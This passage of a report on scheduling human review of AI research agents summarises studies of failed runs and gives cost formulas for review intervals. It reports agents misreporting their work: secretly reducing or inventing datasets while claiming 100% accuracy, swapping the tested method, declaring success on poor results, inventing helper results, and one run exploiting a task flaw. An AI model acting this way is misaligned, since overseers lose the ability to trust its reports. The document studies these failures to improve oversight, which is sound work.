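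Some advice also has to be given only once. In a study of alloys, Fei and colleagues distinguish between technical fixes that the system can save and reuse, such as a rule protecting shared processors, and choices that must be made for every new run, such as its goal and when to end it. AutoResearchClaw also saves lessons, including feedback people give when it stops for them, and halves their weight every 30 days. Comparing single runs will therefore miss any benefit of a stop to the next project.

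### An experiment that did vary frequency

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes a cleaner test of check-in frequency, though its agent played a crafting game instead of doing research. The developers varied how many times the agent had to fail before it asked a human expert for help.

How often the agent should ask a human depended on the difficulty of the task. On the easier task, making a wooden sword, it succeeded every time even if it waited for five failures before asking. On the harder one, making a stone pickaxe, its success rate fell sharply once it waited for more than three. Waiting for three failures instead of one cut human participation from nearly 30% to 10%, so asking after every failure used a lot of human time for little gain.

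An agent playing a game can usually tell when an attempt has failed. But the T10 run finished its code, logged its numbers and produced a paper, so a rule that requests human help after several failures might never have triggered. Researchers can use that rule for code crashes, though they need a different trigger for experiments that run without errors and produce nonsense.

Developers are already choosing approval points without evidence on whether stopping more often improves the research. In *NORA*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) require approval of the research direction, sensitive data access, synthetic data, the narrative report and submission. In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) put approval gates between stages but acknowledge that their case studies don't establish a general gain in quality.

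A better trial would keep the advice constant and vary only how often the system stops to receive it. Live researchers could give each run the same amount of attention, divided among three, six or twelve stops, and human reviewers could then judge the papers and code without knowing the schedule. Reliably distinguishing a 70% acceptance rate from a 50% one would require about 90 papers per schedule. AutoResearchClaw costs $3 to $15 a run in model fees, so the fees for two schedules would total at most $2,700, though the researchers' and reviewers' time would cost far more.

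## What do reported failures show about when to review?

Without a trial like that, accounts of failed runs are the next best evidence, because their logs can show when a mistake began and how long it lasted. The earliest review that could have caught the mistake is easier to identify if we know when it began, which record first showed it, when a person noticed it, and what that person had to inspect.

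### Four projects and where they broke down

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to turn four machine learning ideas into finished papers. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the research, planned it, and evaluated the results, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments.

| Project | Idea | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
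| Card game | Teach players to agree on signals with unfamiliar partners | The agent wrote a simplified prototype and kept returning to an outdated game library | Failed during coding |
| Planning | Train a planner together with a model of an unpredictable environment | The agent dropped the planning method, and the test was too easy | Failed at evaluation |
| Perception | Train a model to preserve the meaning of an image instead of every pixel | The plan didn't suit the method, and the code supplied false rewards | Failed at evaluation |
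| Jailbreak detection | Spot attempts to trick a chatbot by measuring how much its answers vary | The detection method didn't work | The system studied why it failed, and a conference accepted the paper |

The conference, Agents4Science 2025, required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

Trehan and Chopra describe six recurring types of failure. The agents defaulted to libraries and datasets familiar from their training, simplified methods that were hard to implement, and lost track of earlier decisions in long sessions. They also declared success despite poor results, lacked practical knowledge of the field, and designed experiments that couldn't answer the question. Trehan and Chopra identified these types by observation and did not count how often each occurred.

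### What could a plan review catch?

The perception project's plan had a basic fault. The project built on Dreamer, which learns by acting in a simulated environment and seeing what happens. The agent planned to train Dreamer on a fixed set of recordings of random actions, which left it no way to explore. Anyone who knew Dreamer could have seen the problem before the agent wrote any code, but it became apparent only when the system evaluated the experiment's output.

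Trehan and Chopra had already sent the idea for this project to experts who had worked on the two papers that inspired it, and one warned that the approach could lose fine detail. But the experts saw the idea before the agents wrote the experimental plan, so they had no chance to spot the mismatch with Dreamer.

In the planning project, experts warned before the run that the method would be complicated and need a lot of computation, but the agents still planned to run it in six hours on one graphics processor. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in the first hour, and at that pace it would have needed more than 100 hours. An early review accomplishes little if the run can start without anyone answering the reviewer's objection.

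A plan also sets the tests that decide whether a method works. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked Agent Laboratory and Sakana's template-free system for four pitfalls: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and reporting only favourable results. They gave both systems a newly invented puzzle, so the underlying models couldn't have memorised the answers. In the puzzle, a program has to learn a hidden rule about strings of coloured shapes.

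The systems first had to choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, even though the order changed from run to run. Sakana's system chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 18% of the time when it couldn't see the best known score for each dataset, and 47% of the time when it could.

Both systems made this choice before running any experiments, so a person could have questioned it when approving the plan. The pattern was visible only across hundreds of runs, since four datasets from the top of a list can look reasonable in a single plan. A reviewer would need to see the rejected options and ask the reason for the choice.

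Agent Laboratory also chose its metrics at the planning stage. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed a certain metric first, it reported only that metric. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was picking metrics to make its results look better, but an arbitrary choice can still leave out the measure a scientist cares about.

### What would the first results have shown?

Some faults arise only when the code runs. While rewriting Dreamer for the perception project, the coding agent passed zeros to the program instead of the real rewards, so the part that learns which situations lead to rewards learned nothing. The rewritten version performed 95% below published results, which made it useless as a baseline for judging the new idea.

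A person could have caught this by running the baseline alone and comparing its score with the published one. The same check would have exposed the opposite problem in the planning project, which used FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. The baseline and the new method both avoided every fall, so the experiment couldn't show whether the new method was safer.

The jailbreak project also produced degenerate outputs, which contained little useful information. The software didn't flag them, and a person found them during evaluation. Trehan and Chopra say the agents tend to overlook such failures because they rely on summary reports instead of raw logs. Anyone who checks the data early should therefore read a few of the actual outputs.

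Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems used data improperly by giving 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the program had seen the test answers.

Sakana's system and Agent Laboratory both sometimes changed the data without permission, though neither had trained on the test data. Sakana's system used a reduced or invented dataset in five of 20 runs, and three of those five reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. In one of those two runs, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping.

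In ordinary research, nobody knows in advance the highest score a system can legitimately reach, so 100% might look like a breakthrough. The name of the data file and the number of examples loaded are better evidence of whether the system is using the right data, and both are available as soon as the first experiment starts. A reviewer who checked them then could have stopped the run before the system based any further work on the wrong data.

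### Why did two well-engineered studies fail?

In the planning project, training ran too slowly, so Claude Code replaced the planning method the project was supposed to test with a more standard one. It recorded this as a "New Strategy", and the evaluation agent noticed only after the experiment that the code no longer matched the hypothesis. A change like this would be a good trigger for a pause, because the person would only have to decide whether the new method is still worth testing.

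An agent's research can also go wrong when its code works. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given a new kind of data. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference.

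Each agent had six days in total, $3,000 of model use, and access to graphics processors. The agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People patched a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice on the science.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6. The personas paper used apparently hand-picked traits, a small training set with little justification, and a measure that might have been circular. The detector paper argued from a few failed attempts that no detector of this kind could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow.

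The agents had made the decisive choices early. The personas agent planned up to 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some positive results, and never seriously tried the other two methods. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining five days developing its negative result.

A plan review would probably not have prevented this, because the original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. A reviewer who checked the work at the end of the first day would have learned much more. Both agents had narrowed their search by then, but five days remained. There might not have been a draft yet, so the reviewer would have needed the research log, including which ideas each agent had dropped and how much data it had used to reject them.

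The agents did get warnings from AI reviewers. Their own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds, and in its last report on the detector paper it raised nearly the same objection as Nguyen. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A rule that paused the run after two rejections would have brought in a person with the authority to change direction.

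Such a rule depends on the AI reviewer's judgement, though, which may be unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were poor, so the reviewer may have been recognising bad work or rejecting everything. If it rejects everything, the pause would come after every second review, regardless of quality. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, so the choice of reviewer would also affect when a person was called.

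The research team checked in near the original deadline, when the agents reported that their papers still fell short. The team gave them 24 more hours but didn't suggest a new approach. The personas agent spent nine of those hours testing a new method, which failed, and neither paper became acceptable. The experiment doesn't show whether expert advice would have helped.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found many of the same problems. This agent spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments and writing. A check-in at the end of the third day would have come too late, but a pause at half the budget would have left $1,500 to redirect.

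### What is left for a final audit?

Other errors arise when a system decides what to report. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed count of them. Its system turns raw scientific data, such as earthquake recordings or chest X-rays, into a paper in about half an hour. Fixed code, rather than a language model, checks the work at the end of the idea and experiment stages. If the work fails, the agent receives the reason and has to try again.

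Across 36 runs, the checks rejected 115 attempts to finish a stage. Only four runs passed both stages the first time.

| Reason for rejection | Idea stage | Experiment stage |
|---|---|---|
| Result selection | 0 | 60 |
| Required information left blank | 25 | 24 |
| Exaggerated claim of novelty | 2 | 0 |
| Too few candidate ideas | 1 | 0 |
| Number not found in the program's output | 0 | 1 |
| Raw data not examined | 0 | 1 |
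| Number of statistical tests missing or too low | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 87 |

Li and colleagues write that two thirds of all rejections concerned result selection, but their table gives 60 of 115, or 52%. The two-thirds figure fits the experiment stage alone, where result selection accounted for 60 of 87 rejections. In 51 of those 60 cases, the agent had kept a statistically non-significant analysis in the paper as a finding. Most of the other nine were problems with naming the main result.

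Only one rejection concerned a number that the system couldn't trace to its program's output. This is encouraging, but a traceable number can still be useless, like the zeros in AutoResearchClaw's T10 run.

To deal with weak results, the system removes most non-significant analyses from the paper and keeps them only in the log. It removed 67 of 332 analyses, about a fifth. It still counts them when correcting for the number of statistical tests, which is good practice, but someone who reads only the paper won't know what else the system tried. A final audit should therefore include the list of removed analyses.

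An automated check also has to be able to stop the run. In one of the 36 runs, the experiment stage never passed its check, yet the system still drafted a full paper.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems choose the version of an experiment that happens to do best on the test data. Researchers normally choose between versions using separate validation data and save the test data for a final measurement. Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions and reversed their test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result.

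Both systems' choices changed after the reversal, so they were not ignoring the test scores. Sakana's system chose the best-validated version 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% of the time after it. It had never chosen the worst-validated version before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterward. Agent Laboratory changed less, choosing the best-validated version 78.5% of the time before and 43.5% after.

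### How much do logs and code help an auditor?

Readers of a paper can't see the versions that the system left out. To measure how much this matters, Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code. For each pitfall, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem.

| Pitfall | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
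|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the auditor was almost useless when it had only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped most with leaked data, which is a fault in the code. Because the auditor received both together, the test can't show how much each contributed.

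The auditor still raised many false alarms, with rates from 22% for leaked data to 42% for convenient benchmarks. If its mistakes were independent, a sound paper checked for all four pitfalls would get at least one false alarm about 77% of the time. A person would have to examine nearly every paper, although the auditor's flags could help the reviewer decide where to start.

The study didn't test human auditors, and their results may also be different. Luo and colleagues added some of the faults themselves, including data leaks, and changed the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally could be harder to find. Even so, the gap between 51% and 74% strongly supports giving reviewers the full record.

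### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the main failures by the earliest review that could reasonably have caught them. In several cases software detected the failure first, and the published account doesn't record when a person noticed it.

| Earliest useful review | Failure | When it began | First record | First noticed | What had to be inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Dreamer trained on fixed recordings | Planning | Experimental plan | At evaluation, after the experiment | Plan and training method |
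| Plan review | Datasets chosen by list order or ease | Planning | Plan or idea file | By researchers, across many runs | Chosen and rejected datasets |
| Early look at data | Zeros used as rewards | Rewriting the baseline | Training output | After training had begun | Rewards and baseline score |
| Early look at data | FrozenLake test too easy | Planning | First baseline score | By software, after the experiment | Scores of both methods |
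| Early look at data | Dataset reduced or invented | Coding | Data-loading code | By researchers, after the run | Code and logs |
| Early look at data | Degenerate outputs | First experiments | Raw outputs | By a person, at evaluation | Raw outputs |
| Mid-run look at direction | Planning method replaced | When training ran slowly | Session log | By software, after the experiment | Code and original hypothesis |
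| Mid-run look at direction | Promising ideas dropped too soon | First 5 to 14 hours | Research log | By the original authors, after the run | Finished paper |
| Final audit | Weak results presented as findings | End of the experiments | Proposed results | By software, immediately | All analyses and their significance |
| Final audit | Versions chosen by test score | Comparing versions | Scores and selection log | By researchers, in a planned test | Results of every version |

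An early look at the data catches the most failures here, but ten selected examples can't show how common each kind of failure is. Early review helps because the first results expose mistakes in both the plan and the code before most of the computing is done.

### Which errors spoil later work?

An error needs early review if later work depends on it. The false rewards made every comparison in the perception project meaningless, and the detector agent's early rejections shaped the next five days of work. If the plant scientist's program misreads its labels, the first experiment can reveal the fault after 18 minutes, before the other 39 repeat it.

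Other errors affect only one output, and reviewing for them can wait. Claude Code described work as "the first ever paper" in its field, and Trehan and Chopra toned down such claims while editing. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' papers ran onto a tenth page, and the conference would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit, but an editor could shorten them without repeating an experiment.

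Choosing versions by their test scores can bias the reported results and also spoil later work, because Agent Laboratory and Sakana's system both use the chosen version as the starting point for further experiments. A final audit could detect the bias only after it had influenced many choices. It would be better to hide the test scores from the selection step before the run starts, and a person could confirm this when approving the plan.

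Some errors stay small because software catches them quickly. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results. The lead agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five before the final draft. These checks need human attention only if the errors become frequent or the lead agent starts missing them.

The kind of error may also be changing. Coding faults ruined much of Trehan and Chopra's work, which used models from 2025, whereas the newer models in Kirgis and colleagues' study handled the engineering but made poor research decisions. The projects differed in many other ways, so this only tentatively suggests that human attention should shift from code towards research direction. Even the newer agents relied on small or artificial datasets, and an early look at the data could have revealed this.

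### Would the earlier review have worked?

Published failures include only mistakes that somebody found and chose to report, so faults that leave little trace are probably missing. Trehan and Chopra describe only four projects, and Kirgis and colleagues only two. The reviewers in the second study had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. Some members of its core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

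The earliest record of a failure is easier to spot in hindsight. Someone who already knows that the rewards were zero will notice them at once in a training log, but a reviewer during the run would see them among thousands of other lines. A well-timed review can also miss a problem if the reviewer asks the wrong question. A-Lab's researchers checked their target list before the experiments and still included already known materials.

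For most of the failures in the table, nobody tried the review that might have caught them. Among the exceptions, experts warned about the cost of the planning project and AI reviewers objected to both papers from Kirgis and colleagues, but the agents carried on in much the same direction.

The jailbreak project went better. When its first experiment failed, an agent reviewed the result and changed the question from how to detect jailbreaks to why the method couldn't detect them, which led to the accepted paper. Trehan and Chopra had chosen this idea because it was easier to carry out than the others, so the same change might not have worked for a harder project.

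## How could a review interval be worked out from this evidence?

The reported failures suggest which points in a run are worth reviewing, but a team also has to decide how many hours to leave between reviews. More frequent reviews take more of a person's time but give the system less time to build on its mistakes. Engineers face the same trade-off when they decide how often to inspect a railway track or save the state of a long computation. The simplest version of their calculation takes only a few lines.

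### A formula for the interval

Suppose a person reviews the work every τ (tau) hours, and each review costs *c* dollars. Errors occur at random at an average rate of λ (lambda) per hour, and each hour of work between an error and its discovery wastes *w* dollars. Assume for now that the reviewer always finds any error, and that λτ is small, so two errors rarely fall in the same interval.

Reviews then cost *c*/τ per hour. The chance of an error in any one interval is about λτ. The error is as likely to come early as late, so on average it does damage for half the interval and wastes *w*τ/2. Spread over the τ hours of the interval, the expected waste is λ*w*τ/2 per hour, which gives

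hourly cost ≈ *c*/τ + λ*w*τ/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal:

best τ = √(2*c*/λ*w*)

In an invented example, a review costs $100, errors occur once every 100 hours on average (λ = 0.01), and each hour after an error wastes $50. The best interval is then √(200/0.5), or 20 hours. At that interval, reviews and wasted work each cost $5 an hour, for a total of $10 an hour.

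Reviewing every 10 hours or every 40 hours would raise the total cost to only $12.50. Because the interval depends on the square root of the error rate, the team's estimate of that rate can be wrong by a factor of four before the extra cost reaches that level. This is reassuring because few teams know their error rate well.

Suppose each review catches an existing error with probability *p*, so that catching one takes 1/*p* reviews on average. The first review comes, on average, half an interval after the error, and each later review comes one interval after the last, so the error lasts an average of (1/*p* − 1/2)τ hours. Replacing the 1/2 in the cost formula with 1/*p* − 1/2 gives a best interval of √(*c*/(λ*w*(1/*p* − 1/2))). If reviews in the invented example catch errors only half the time, the best interval falls to about 11.5 hours and the total cost rises to about $17 an hour.

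That calculation assumes each review has an independent chance of finding the error. A person who reads only manuscripts would miss the duplicated test examples in Sakana's accepted paper no matter how many times she read it. More frequent reviews don't help with an error like that, so she would have to inspect something besides the manuscript.

### The same calculation for computer crashes

A long computation saves its state at intervals so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last save, or checkpoint. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) explains that a shorter period leaves less work to repeat after a crash but spends more time saving. Young's formula sets the period at √(2*C*μ) + *C*, where *C* is the time a save takes and μ is the average time between failures. In the invented example, a $100 review costs as much as two hours of work at $50 an hour, and errors are 100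 hours apart, so √(2 × 2 × 100) again gives 20 hours. The extra *C* counts the saving time itself, so if the agents had to stand idle for two hours during each review, the full cycle would last 22 hours. The formula is an approximation that holds only when *C* is small compared with μ.

Unlike a crash, a research error can go unnoticed for days. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) studies computing errors that are detected late. It corrects an earlier analysis and shows that the delay does not change the best interval between checkpoints, as long as the computer can keep all its old ones. This condition matters for research too, because if Tuesday's review misses a fault from Monday, the approved version contains the fault and the team needs an older copy to go back to.

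### Should the intervals be equal?

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies inspection timing to AI agents that carry out tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart or editing an image. Its model gives each step its own chance of success and counts the time a user spends confirming the result, searching back for the first wrong step and waiting for the agent to redo the rest. A program works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

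In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, these checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, or 13.5%, compared with checking only at the end. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task about 4.5% slower when it came late. The tasks lasted minutes and had clear right answers, so the percentages won't apply to research, but the pattern probably will, because an early error can spoil more of the work that follows.

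Each confirmation also took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because people had fewer new steps to consider. If part of a review's cost is proportional to the amount of new work, that part comes to the same amount per hour however often the person checks, so only the fixed part affects the best interval. Suppose $25 of the $100 review is for opening the logs and remembering the project, and the rest is for reading the new work. The best interval is then √(50/0.5), or 10 hours, half the original answer.

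The opposite happens if the reviewer rereads the whole draft each time. In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) prove that when longer drafts take more effort to review, a fixed number of reviews should come early, with gaps that stay the same or widen. When reviews take negligible effort, their model gives nearly equal gaps.

They tested six schedules on ten-stage tasks, with language models playing both the reviewer and the judge:

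| Stages reviewed | Related-work sections, quality out of 10 | Text read | Web pages, quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 |

The amount of text read is measured in tokens. For the related-work sections, average scores for the five schedules with reviews differ by at most 0.2 points, little more than the uncertainty in each average. Three late reviews did as well there as any other schedule but required more than three times as much reading as three early ones. On the web pages, the evenly spaced schedule beat one of the two schedules with widening gaps. The results support reviewing early to save reading time, but they are weak evidence that widening gaps improve the work.

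A fixed interval also doesn't adjust to how well a run is going. *Cadence* (2026) used software to inspect coding agents every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Runs that were already in trouble solved 23.9% of their problems with the shortest interval and 14.2% with the longest. Healthy runs solved at least 88% of their problems with sparse inspection, at lower cost. In the formula's terms, λ differs between runs. If a struggling run makes errors nine times as often as a healthy one, its reviews should be three times as close together. A team could therefore start with short intervals and lengthen them once the first results look sound.

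Averages also don't show which stages have the most errors. A 20-hour interval is longer than the plant scientist's whole overnight run, so using it would mean skipping the early look at the data.

### Which inputs do the published cases supply?

The input *w* is easier to find than the others. The clearest figure for it comes from ScientistTwo, a Google Cloud system that tries to improve on published machine learning methods without human intervention. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a task takes 2.5 days and costs $3,765 on average in model use and computing, or about $63 an hour.

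| Input | Closest published figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review, *c* | $150 an hour for the human researchers in Chen and colleagues' study | How long a useful review of a run takes |
| Error rate, λ | 57 errors that the beamline scientist caught first, in about 50 hours | The errors nobody caught, and rates for unsupervised runs |
| Waste per hour, *w* | About $63 for ScientistTwo | How much of the work after an error is really lost |
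| Chance of catching an error, *p* | None for people reviewing a run in progress | A test with known errors |

Suppose a one-hour review at $150 is enough for ScientistTwo, and that all work after a serious error is wasted. If each 60-hour run has one serious error on average, the formula suggests a review about every 17 hours. If only one run in ten has one, the interval is about 54 hours, which is so close to the length of a run that it amounts to reviewing the finished paper. A team can't determine from published evidence which error rate applies, but it could estimate the rate from its own logs if it recorded when each error began as well as when someone found it.

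The beamline rate of just over one error an hour is far too high for the simple formula. It would mean more than 20 errors in 20 hours, many of them small. A team should therefore count only errors that spoil later work, since a wrong citation, for example, wastes almost nothing until the paper is published.

The $63 also leaves out laboratory materials and the time of anyone who relies on a wrong result. For physical experiments, *w* could be much larger and could change from hour to hour.

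### When does the formula give the wrong answer?

In the formula, damage builds up hour by hour until a person notices. But an agent that emails confidential data or uses up the only sample does all its damage at once. Reviewing that action an hour later is hardly better than a week later, so a person has to approve it beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

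In these cases, requiring approval is worthwhile if the review costs less than the chance of harm times the size of the harm times the chance that the reviewer prevents it. If a plan has a 2% chance of ruining a $20,000 sample, the expected loss is $400. A $100 review then pays for itself if the reviewer would prevent the loss more than a quarter of the time.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer checks equally well however many reviews she does. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests become too frequent or put them under time pressure. In the invented example, suppose the reviewer catches every error at 20-hour intervals but only half at 10-hour intervals, because twice as many requests tire her. The expected waste rises from $5 to $7.50 an hour, and the total cost of reviews doubles. Halving the interval reduces the waste only if she still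 catches more than two thirds of the errors.

Very rare reviews also have a drawback. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that someone who sees only unusual cases may lose familiarity with how the system normally behaves, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in factory control rooms in 1983. It adds that applying this to software agents is an analogy, and that nobody has measured the effect there. It also recommends that each request name the outcome at stake and ask a question the reviewer can answer in one line. That would lower *c*, but a one-line answer won't help with a problem the question doesn't mention.

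### Who has time for all these reviews?

Even a well-chosen interval may require more reviewing time than people have. A run that continues day and night, with a one-hour review every 20 hours, takes 8.4 hours of reviewing a week. One person reviewing 40 hours a week could cover at most four such runs.

Adding agents makes this worse. If eight agents share a fault and each wastes $50 an hour, the best interval falls from 20 hours to about 7. If each review also takes eight times as long because there is eight times as much to read, the formula gives 20 hours again, but each review takes a full working day.

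Nam and colleagues ran ScientistTwo on 107 problems from recent conference papers, and it produced 86 papers that improved on the published result. Reviewing every run three times while it was in progress, at an hour per review, would have taken about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. ScientistTwo instead uses a software critic at most stages. Nine experienced reviewers assessed 33 of the finished papers, and Nam and colleagues report only automated evaluation for the other 53.

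Human reviewers gave the papers an average of 3.7 out of 5 for overall readiness. In direct comparison with accepted human papers, the papers were level overall, slightly behind on method and ahead on experiments. But reviewers rated only the 33 papers based on problems from one conference, NeurIPS, and these may not represent the other 53. Checking 33 of the 86 papers at random would have allowed a stronger conclusion for the same effort. If six or more of the 86 were seriously flawed, a random sample of 33 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that fewer than six were.

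A team can't work out how much human review a system will need from its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. The paper also cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, mostly outside research, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, far fewer than the thousands of actions in some research runs.

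Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the backlog from the researcher's side in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026). They gave groups of coding agents a research topic and told them to keep making progress. Within weeks, the agents had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate would take them months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they don't vouch for the rest. In a survey of 637 scientists that they cite, 46% of those whose work AI had sped up used over a quarter of the time saved to check its output.

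### Matching the depth of review to the stakes

If people can't read everything closely, they can review some results more closely than others. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) proposes three tiers of review. Software would check all results for consistency, format and basic statistics. People would inspect a random sample and anything the software flags, and they would fully review only high-stakes claims.

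Mo would also pause a run for human review when it moves to a new stage, when the agent's confidence drops, when the run reaches a set amount of computing or number of experiments, or when its output looks abnormal. Agents could explore freely while looking for ideas, with stricter review once someone wants to assert a claim. This would save a lot of reviewing, since most ideas don't work out. But an exploring agent can still spend money or damage equipment, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study made their worst decisions while exploring, when they dropped promising ideas too soon.

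For ScientistTwo, a budget trigger at half the average cost would pause the run after about $1,900. A stage trigger would also suit its design, because the system tries each idea on a small part of the data before running it on the full dataset. A person could look at the first results just before the more expensive experiments begin.

ScientistTwo's own audits show what the automated tier can do. Before a correction step, software judged that the method section matched the code in only 39 of 50 papers, and it found 19 faulty references among 1,840. The team excluded one paper because it had exploited a flaw in its task. After the corrections, the remaining 49 all passed both checks. Looking up references doesn't require an expert. But because software did both the correcting and the checking, the perfect final scores are weak evidence about errors the audits weren't built to find.

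Automated auditors can also miss problems a specialist would consider basic. In one example from *DiscoveryAgent*, a coding agent's report dropped a warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it, and all three auditing agents missed the omission. This is a reason to include unflagged work in the sample that humans review.

Mo also suggests lighter oversight for agents that people have checked extensively in the same field. That is sensible if the earlier checks were careful, but hasty approvals would also lead to fewer reviews, as they do under SmartPause's threshold. Mo proposes the tiers as a starting point for testing. A fair test would give two teams the same number of reviewing hours, have one use the tiers and the other read every paper briefly, and count the planted errors each team found.

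### Displays for many papers at once

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) describes a display that can help people choose which papers by automated science systems to read. Pal and Mueller demonstrated it on the first 103 papers from FARS, a system that ran for more than 417 hours starting in February 2026. FARS wrote over 166 papers in that time, about one every two and a half hours.

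AIMC has seven views:

| View | What a reviewer can look for |
|---|---|
| Quality distribution | The spread of review scores |
| Weakness network | Faults that tend to occur together |
| Weakness comparison | Faults more common in low-scoring papers |
| Weakness evolution | Faults that persist as the system continues |
| Theme evolution | Shifts in the research topics |
| Domain comparison | Fields where the system does better or worse |
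| Novelty–impact map | Unusual papers that deserve a closer look |

Pal and Mueller suggest starting with the scores, then looking for repeated faults and where they persist, then picking papers for an expert to read. In the FARS collection, weak baseline comparisons, missing related work and limited statistical testing were more common in low-scoring papers. A person who noticed a repeated fault could correct the system's instructions once instead of criticising the same fault in dozens of papers. The views could also reveal patterns that can't be seen in any single paper, as long as the underlying reviews mention them.

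The last condition is important because the scores and criticisms come from an automated reviewer. A fault missing from its criticisms won't appear in any view, however many papers share it. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, a range AIMC labels "Acceptable", so the scores do little to distinguish most papers. *FARS* (2026), the developers' own account of the system, advises using automated scores to rank systems, not to estimate chances of acceptance, and calls its human evaluation stricter. Pal and Mueller state that AIMC doesn't validate scientific claims, so a human reviewer it directs to a paper still has to find out whether the paper is right.

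### How accurate is the human reviewer?

All these schemes end with a person's judgement, and the formula shows how much depends on the accuracy of that judgement. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the best way to verify a result, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. They place human judgement in the bottom band, along with weak signals and the opinions of AI models. A reviewer's approval is an untested check until somebody measures how often the reviewer is right.

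The little evidence available gives no reason to assume that *p* is close to 1. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests designed to reveal a particular fault. If a reviewer's confidence doesn't match her accuracy, asking her how sure she is won't give a reliable estimate of *p*.

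A team could estimate *p*, the chance that a reviewer catches an error, by planting known faults in some of the work, such as shuffled labels or a baseline with the wrong settings, and counting how many the reviewers find. The reviewers would need to know that such tests happen but not when, and the team would have to remove the planted faults afterwards. If the planted faults were easier to find than real ones, the estimate would be too high.

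Two reviewers who check the same work independently can provide an estimate of *p*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, without anyone planting errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60%. If her 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are about 20. The two reviewers found 16 between them, so about four remain. With *p* at 0.6, the best interval in the invented example is about 13 hours. The estimate will be too optimistic if both reviewers miss the same difficult errors, as two people trained in the same laboratory might.

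A reviewer's accuracy also depends on the records available to her. Of the 24 working systems Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. If a system released neither seeds nor traces, an outside reviewer may be unable to check a suspicious result, however much time she has.

### What do scientists want to check?

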